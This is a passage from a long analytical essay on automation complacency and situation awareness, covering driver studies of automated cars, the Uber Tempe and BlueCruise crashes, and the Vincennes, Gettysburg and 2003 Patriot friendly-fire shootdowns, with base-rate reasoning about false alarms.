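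Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it. In Endsley's terms, a driver could perceive the bag (level 1) and understand that it was in the way (level 2), but mispredict what the car would do in the next three seconds (level 3). A camera pointed at the driver's eyes can't detect this mistake about the car.

This explanation probably doesn't cover everyone. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been on the road when it first came into view. They may have looked at it without taking it in, which would be a level 1 failure. Looking away is also risky. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't.

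A bigger weakness is that nobody drove the same route by hand, so the experiments can't show how many people would have hit the bag without automation. The setting may also have made drivers passive, because they knew they were in a study, a backup driver was in the car, and some thought hitting the target would probably be harmless. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

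Another experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, does include manual driving, though in a simulator. Drivers braked or steered significantly later when the car was driving itself, but automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard. The delay came mostly between looking and acting, which fits the Volvo result.

### How a reliable machine makes people stop checking

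Psychologists knew long before automated cars that people are poor at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank clock face. They had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. The task involved no automation, so trust in a machine can't explain the decline.

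In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 participants steer a cursor and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants also had to catch any fault the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with the constant system caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for people with the variable one. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught failures very well with either system.

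People in this experiment were able to monitor the machine well, but they stopped checking it when it behaved consistently and they had other work to do. A driver with a phone is in much the same position. The experiment is weaker evidence that greater reliability itself causes complacency, because it mainly compared constant reliability with changing reliability. Even its better system missed one fault in eight, a rate nobody would accept in a car's steering.

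If unpredictable failures keep people alert, a small failure might prepare a driver for a serious one. The second Volvo experiment roughly tests this. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may recover within 15 minutes, or that experiencing one kind of failure doesn't prepare drivers for another. Drivers may also have learned from the drift that they didn't need to act, because the car eventually steered back by itself if they did nothing.

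### What drivers do with the attention they save

Automation can also improve a driver's awareness. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) compared manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. In what they call highly automated driving, the car also steers.

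Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the maximum when driving by hand, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% when the car also steered. Drivers given a task on a screen in the car completed 12% more of it with cruise control than when driving by hand, and 161% more when the car also steered. A likely reason for the larger increase is that a person who is steering has to look at the road every few seconds.

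Awareness improved when drivers spent this spare attention on their surroundings, usually because someone had asked them to or they had another reason. In one of the simulator studies in the review, drivers with adaptive cruise control answered 83% of SAGAT questions correctly, compared with 68% for drivers without it. In a real military convoy, researchers told drivers to look for objects, and the drivers spotted 47% of them when their vehicle followed automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves. But in a small study where drivers also had to do visual tasks inside the car, they were less likely to notice sheep and police cars at the roadside with automation (63%) than without it (77%).

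Left to themselves, many drivers of automated cars don't watch the road. In one simulator study, people spent 32.5% of the time using a DVD player when the car drove itself and 2.6% when they drove. In a test-track study, eight of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car even though the researchers had warned them that its steering might fail.

Many of these studies involved more capable automation than is available in most cars today. The usual kind is level 2, or partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to watch the road at all times. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies of level 2 driving with 1,482 participants. The table gives differences from manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

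| Outcome | Difference with level 2 automation | Sign of publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | None (0.04) | Yes |
| Looking away from the road | More (0.51) | No |
| Side tasks, all studies | Slightly more (0.28) | Yes |
| Side tasks, simulators only | Much more (0.76) | Not tested separately |
| Side tasks, real roads only | No significant difference (0.11) | Not tested separately |

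The workload result seems to contradict the earlier review, but de Winter and colleagues averaged only self-ratings and included cars with more automation, while Vasta and Biondi also counted measures such as heart rate and reaction times. Drivers who have to supervise the automation may have swapped one kind of work for another.

The finding on glances is the most certain of the three. The increase in side tasks comes almost entirely from three simulator samples, so it's much less certain that it happens on real roads. However, two of the pooled studies found that drivers with experience of level 2 systems turned to side tasks more when the automation was on, so averages that include many beginners could understate the problem among owners.

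### Out of the loop, and how long it takes to get back in

Merat and colleagues (2019), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" Concept in Automated Driving*, proposed classifying drivers by whether they are physically controlling the car and whether they are monitoring the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even while steering.

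These terms describe what the driver is doing, not who has authority. A driver texting in a level 2 car is out of the loop by Merat's definition, even though they can still brake at any moment and so have the authority of someone on the loop.

The definition also depends heavily on what counts as monitoring. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed were on the loop if monitoring only means looking at the road, but many were out of the loop if it also means knowing what the car is about to do. The second meaning is closer to situation awareness but much harder to measure, because researchers can film a driver's eyes but have to ask what the driver expects.

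Takeover time is how long a driver needs to respond when the automation fails or signals the driver to take over. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which the car ahead braked hard just as the automation stopped controlling the speed. Drivers took 1.60 seconds to brake after first looking at the car ahead, compared with 0.85 seconds in manual driving. Looking late can't explain the difference, because both times were measured from the first look.

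Early warnings make a big difference. When the automation failed two seconds before a curve and sounded an alarm only at that moment, all five drivers went off the road. In another experiment, inattentive drivers who were warned five or seven seconds ahead avoided a stationary object. But those with only five seconds checked their mirrors less and were more likely to brake than to steer around it. They had time to avoid the object safely, but perhaps not to check the next lane.

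Drivers whose hands are off the wheel also have to put them back before they can steer. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study in which partial automation reached its limit in a bend, and none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. Reaching for the wheel lengthened their steering reaction times, which ranged from 1.18 to 1.74 seconds.

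A car can't warn the driver about a problem it doesn't detect. If it fails to recognise a stopped vehicle, for example, the driver's takeover time starts when the driver notices the vehicle. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* makes a related legal argument that anyone judging a driver's guilt should consider what the driver could realistically have done, because a sudden failure may not leave enough time to regain situation awareness.

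### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while a paid operator supervised it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

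The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, and the operator got an audible alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

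The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, she was watching television on it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automation. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera faced the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

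The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. That seems right given 5.6 seconds, but the Volvo experiments suggest that some people who saw her might still have waited for the car to brake, particularly if it had stopped for pedestrians on earlier trips.

### Hands-free cars and driver monitoring

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a commercially available level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways. In San Antonio on 24 February, one hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another hit stationary vehicles in a work zone, killing two people. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the Ford drivers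 nor the automation braked or steered away.

The San Antonio driver was looking for a charging station, according to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve safety*. His car was going nearly 75 mph, a speed at which it would travel about 220 feet during a two-second glance at a screen. The car's monitoring system detected some of his inattention and gave him two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

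In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It also found that Ford's monitoring system "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement" (quoted in Collision Repair Mag). The system missed some glances away from the road. The NTSB asked for better monitoring, federal performance standards and crash data recording. Ford replied that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

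The finding of overreliance is better supported for the San Antonio crash than for the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB also found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by her phone and travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit, so she might well have crashed without any automation. Vasta and Biondi's finding on glances makes overreliance plausible in the San Antonio crash but doesn't prove it, because people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. The United States doesn't require these systems to record data in a crash, so it is hard to tell whether people who use them crash more often than people who don't.

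WardsAuto notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened its own investigation. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in January 2025, citing BlueCruise's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speeds and in the dark. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, complained that carmakers explain such limits only in the owner's manual, which many people never finish. Reading all of it might not be enough, since 16 of the 60 Volvo drivers crashed after a course on the car's limits.

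Driver monitoring has been more successful at keeping people's eyes on the road than at preparing them to act. In the Volvo experiments, reminders raised the share of time drivers spent looking at the road from 76% to 93% in one five-second stretch before the object. But in at least the second experiment, a person in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders, and an automatic camera system may miss more than a person does.

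The monitoring in some cars also apparently fails to wake drivers who fall asleep. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited them in a letter urging the regulator to act. The videos can't show how common this is, because people are more likely to film a driver who is asleep than one who is awake.

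Victor and colleagues propose two solutions. Carmakers can build automation that doesn't need the driver as a backup, or they can make it clear to drivers that they are in charge and must share control the whole time. The first requires a car that can handle a stopped vehicle by itself. The second might work with today's technology, but it would probably mean making drivers do some of the steering again, and buyers like hands-free systems because they don't have to steer.

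## Aegis warships: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Unlike the Volvo drivers who crashed, most of whom had left a decision to the car, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the important decisions themselves. On 3 July 1988 they mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Just before the captain fired, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing the whole way.

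In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet that was about to land on its aircraft carrier. Its crew had worse data than the Vincennes crew and didn't know it.

### What Aegis does and what it leaves to people

Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis follows many aircraft at once, gives each a track number and shares the tracks with other ships over a data link. It displays them in the combat information center, the room where the crew directs combat. The ships also carried identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a code from its transponder. Airliners and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II.

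Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) explains that people still had to judge that, and that the radar operators on the Vincennes couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

People also had to fire the missile, so the crew were in the loop. The captain turned a key, the anti-air warfare coordinator selected the missile, and a third person authorized the launch.

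### Seven minutes

The Airbus took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas airport, which airliners shared with the Iranian military. By then the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other one that books and equipment fell off the desks.

Under standing orders, the crew labelled any aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He then saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

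| Local time | Recorded distance and height | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | Labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported the military code and relabelled the track as an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Warned it again, while the captain held fire |
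| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began reporting a descent soon afterwards |
| 10:24:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Fired, with the captain turning the key five seconds later |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Saw the first missile hit |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor's IFF console picked up replies from one area at a time, which he had to move by hand. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Investigators couldn't confirm this, but the main Aegis computers received only the Airbus's Mode III code.

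The captain, Will Rogers, got most of his information about the aircraft from spoken reports. He considered the gunboats the more immediate threat and kept his large screen on them. He relied on his chief air-defence adviser, who had a small readout that would have shown the Airbus climbing. The adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout. The adviser later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

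Other crew members had the right heights. In radio warnings to the aircraft, they gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Anyone who heard those warnings in order would have known the aircraft was climbing.

### Why did they report a descent?

Most of the reports came from the tactical information coordinator, whose own readout showed the aircraft's height. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain them. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

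The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, commanders had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian jets had flown during a sea battle in April. The crew also had in mind an Iraqi attack on another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. These expectations help explain why the F-14 label stuck, but they don't prove that the coordinator made the much stranger mistake of misreading a rising number as a falling one.

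The evidence of stress is better than usual because the computers recorded which buttons people pressed. The anti-air warfare coordinator pressed "engage" four times when he should have selected a weapon. While waiting for him to finish, another operator pressed a request button more than 20 times. But the coordinator was inexperienced, so stress may not have been the only cause of his mistakes. The recordings don't show how stress affected the man who reported the descent.

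Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the tactical information coordinator had mixed up distance and height, or that people had heard his distances as heights. At 10:24:00, a minute before the missiles hit, the Airbus was 12 miles away and a little over 12,000 feet up, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have described either an approach or a descent.

Nobody can check what he said, because the internal circuit he used is not on the list of recorded circuits. Memory is not a reliable substitute, since several people remembered the Airbus at between 7,000 and 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or the hit, but it was above 12,000 feet at launch and still climbing. It fell through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the first missile struck. Some of them may have misremembered what they saw afterwards as happening in the minute before.

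Confusion over track numbers is another possibility. The Vincennes first called the Airbus 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides had given the plane. Three minutes later a British ship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have read that aircraft's height and speed instead of the Airbus's.

One console did call up 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the Airbus at 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380. The match is suggestive, but the tactical information coordinator remembered the change of number, so he is less likely to have been misled by it. The investigators ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft carry the same number at once. The number is known to have changed, but it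 isn't known whether the change affected the crew. *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis of the investigation's unclassified data, explores how far the change could have contributed.

Of the four, display design is the most firmly established as a weakness. The large screens couldn't show live altitudes, so the captain and his adviser had to look at a smaller readout or trust what they heard. This made the mistake harder to catch, but it doesn't explain how the mistake began, because the coordinator's readout did show the altitude.

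The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was close, hadn't answered and could have attacked from 13,000 feet.

The timing partly supports Crowe. More than two minutes before the height reports went wrong, the crew announced that they intended to fire, so the F-14 label and the unanswered warnings had already contributed much to the mistake. But the captain then held fire at 20 miles, and a correct report of a climb in the last half-minute might have made him wait longer.

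### A wrong picture that the whole team shared

No one in the combat information center could follow the gunboats, the Airbus, the radio and the jammed gun at the same time. In a team like this, each person needs to know what their own job requires and get the rest from colleagues. Sharing the work lets the team monitor more than the captain could alone, but he has to trust reports that he has no time to check.

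It can also make one opinion look like several. Three other people supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached it independently. If they had only heard him say so, Rogers had one source rather than four. Another officer stood up and suggested that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the rest of the team kept treating the track as an F-14.

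Crowe at first repeated the mistake to the public, saying that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts these claims with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was climbing and inside the corridor.

The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from the aircraft, and past experience. Most of these reasons would hold even if the aircraft were an F-14, so he could make a good forecast (level 3) without being sure what it was (level 2). Some of his crew did identify it as an airliner. His judgment was easier to make than the one facing the captain of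 the Vincennes, though, because the Airbus was heading for the Vincennes and the Sides wasn't in a gun battle.

The Vincennes is a good test of the idea that keeping people in control protects their awareness, because its crew labelled the aircraft, warned it and chose to fire rather than passively supervising a machine. They still lost track of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which investigators could tell by comparing their accounts with its recorded altitude. Too much work fits the case better than too little, as it did for the students who worked by hand in the target experiment.

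So human control doesn't guarantee awareness, and people who write a policy that relies on an operator's judgement have to consider what she will know when she uses it. The case doesn't show that a machine should have decided, either. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, but he couldn't be certain. The data never proved that the track was an airliner, and a machine that followed the same orders would also have initially treated it as an enemy.

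### What the Navy changed

Fogarty recommended letting the large screens show altitude, finding a way to make the IFF console follow the selected aircraft, and studying how stress affects crews on modern warships. He also wanted some target drones in missile exercises to fly like airliners. Crist suggested measuring how people perform in simulated battles when they have far too much to do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

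The Navy then funded the research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. It developed team training in which crews learn to catch and correct each other's mistakes, and experimental displays that show the evidence for and against a track being hostile. Both address what went wrong on the Vincennes more directly than psychological testing does. A calm adviser can still pass on a wrong altitude, but he is less likely to do so if he has practised questioning such reports, or if a display shows him the evidence that the aircraft is climbing.

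### Gettysburg: when the crew doesn't know what is broken

On 22 December 2024 the Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. American jets had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg then fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

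Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. Patriot crews made a similar mistake in 2003 when they fired on allied jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length from the Navy's heavily redacted investigation, released in December 2025. The ship's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, and it sometimes showed old information or failed to match replies with tracks. Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had also failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown.

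The crew had few good ways to fill the gaps. They had reduced their radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

Worst of all, the people on watch didn't know that the IFF wasn't working. Such a fault makes a missing reply weaker evidence that a track is hostile. As an invented example, suppose that one unidentified track in ten is hostile, and that hostile tracks never answer. If 98% of friendly aircraft answer, a silent track has an 85% chance of being hostile. If a fault blocks half of the friendly replies, the chance falls to 18%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault can therefore reason sensibly from the screen and still be badly wrong.

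But the faults don't fully excuse the decision. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the screens as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" indicating they were friendly. The crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticized people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and trusting the ship's technology too much. They placed most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

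The investigators also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. Flach's objection would apply if they had only labeled the error as low situational awareness, but they also judged the decision against all the information available to him, which is close to Billings's test. They identified faults and missed checks that the Navy could address. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't easily judge how clearly the screens showed that the jets were friendly.

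Too little training together is the best-documented reason for the team's failure to help. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days earlier and took no part in planning the attack on Yemen. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when you think a colleague is wrong, as the officer who stood up on the Vincennes had tried to do.

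Since then the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, including the IFF problem, which also affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives. The software repairs should make this particular mistake less likely, but someone will still need to tell crews when a sensor is broken.

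## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American soldiers using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. Both times the soldiers thought they were firing at an enemy missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy one.

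John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned since 1992 that the Army relied too heavily on Patriot's automation. He argues that the automation turned operators into supervisors, and that the Army didn't adapt the system's design, the training or the staffing to their new job.

### Two modes and about a minute

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it can approve or forbid launches.

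When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. The operator sees the result as a symbol on her screen. One symbol stands for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so a Patriot crew that sees it takes it to mean that a missile is heading for them.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of running the system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorizes the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale. In both, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

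Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley calls the automatic mode's rules "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual cases badly. He also complains that the mode is nearly all or nothing, because it gives operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

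When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Even then, stories circulated of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley says the Army was proud of the system after the war and began to trust it too much.

The time an operator has to object to an engagement depends on the target. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Hawley thinks ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to control directly, so the operator can only watch for a reason to stop one.

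### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado didn't answer an IFF query, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

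The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. One was that the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and was so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet it. The board thought the Army should have used a much narrower definition based on the threat from Iraq.

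IFF should have prevented the mistake. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The ground crew had tested the equipment successfully before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had never loaded. The board thought that the missing code made the accident more likely, although the code wouldn't have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system.

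The crew also lacked their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. Hawley treats the shootdown as a failure of automatic operation, but the British summary says the crew launched the missile.

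Billings's perfect observer, sitting in that van, couldn't have identified the Tornado, but she could have doubted the symbol and waited. The board thinks that would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so their automation bias came partly from their training. Waiting was also risky, because if the symbol had been correct, the missile might have killed them.

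*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators reached a similar view of the crew, finding that the soldiers had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported. It was the only real anti-radiation missile in the three incidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the battery had looked like an enemy missile site from the F-16.

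Other aircrews had similar scares. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on allied pilots who manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft for help when a Patriot locked on to them. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shout at a crew not to shoot. These stories suggest that near misses outnumbered shootdowns, but they don't establish by how much, and a radar lock doesn't mean that a crew was about to fire.

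### The F/A-18: two accounts

Late on 2 April a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk that was on a bombing run near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

In Hawley's account, the F/A-18 shootdown began with a precaution that commanders took after the Tornado was shot down. They wanted a second look before each launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until the launchers were ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker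 searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

In semi-automatic mode, a crew readies a launcher before deciding whether to fire, but with the computer in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, readying one was the decision to fire. Keeping the launchers on standby had given commanders a second look, but it had also made the ordinary order to ready a launcher dangerous. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure, which would be a failure of mode awareness.

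The military investigation described the 2003 case differently, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024). In the investigation's account, one battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre. A second battery made the same mistake, which strengthened everyone's belief in the threat, and the command centre authorized the firing of two missiles.

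Both versions begin with a false missile report, but they differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the Army most needed to make the mode and its consequences obvious. The investigation's version implies that it needed better identification and an independent check. Agreement between two batteries with the same software is weaker evidence than agreement between independent systems, especially if the same interference affects both radars. Hawley discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry, but he published this account 14 years after the event. The Defense Science Board warns that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

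Hawley says an Army board wanted the tactical director reprimanded for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment he considers hindsight bias. But Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that US Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why a rarely wrong computer gives so many false alarms

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is roughly 4,600 friendly flights per missile, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to 1. The base rate, meaning the proportion of tracks that are actually hostile, was therefore tiny.

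Suppose that the computer recognises every real missile but occasionally mistakes a friendly flight for one. The error rates in the table are invented.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | 9 | 96% |

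If a computer correctly identified 99.9% of friendly flights, more than four out of five of its missile alarms would still be false. For an operator to be 95% sure that an alarm was real, the computer could mistake no more than one in about 87,000 friendly flights for a missile.

There were also many chances for error, because several batteries could detect the same aircraft. If all 60 batteries had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false alarms. The real number was surely smaller, since much of the flying took place out of Patriot's range, but the Board also puts the possible total in the millions.

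Patriot's record therefore depends on whether its errors are counted per friendly flight or per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so more than 99.99% of friendly flights were not shot down. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Although the first figure might reassure a general, the second is closer to what an operator needs when a missile symbol appears.

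Even the second figure is too general, because the base rate differs between symbols. The Board's summary lists nine Iraqi ballistic missiles but mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation symbol was false, however accurate the computer was. Broad criteria are especially harmful in that situation, because they add false alarms without detecting any real missiles.

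An operator can still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. In the row with 41 false alarms, if each aircraft carries two people and Patriot never misses, firing at every alarm would kill 82 people, while holding fire would let nine missiles through. Counting only lives, firing would be better if each missile killed more than about nine people. Commanders were worried about chemical warheads, so they could reasonably have expected more deaths than that.

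The main benefit comes from a second source of evidence. Suppose a quick check cleared 90% of the friendly aircraft without delaying any shot at a real missile. It would cut the 41 false alarms to about four and raise the chance that a remaining alarm was real to 69%. But the check would have to use different information, because querying a broken IFF set again wouldn't help. A call to someone who knew that a pair of Tornados was due back might help.

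### Undisciplined automation

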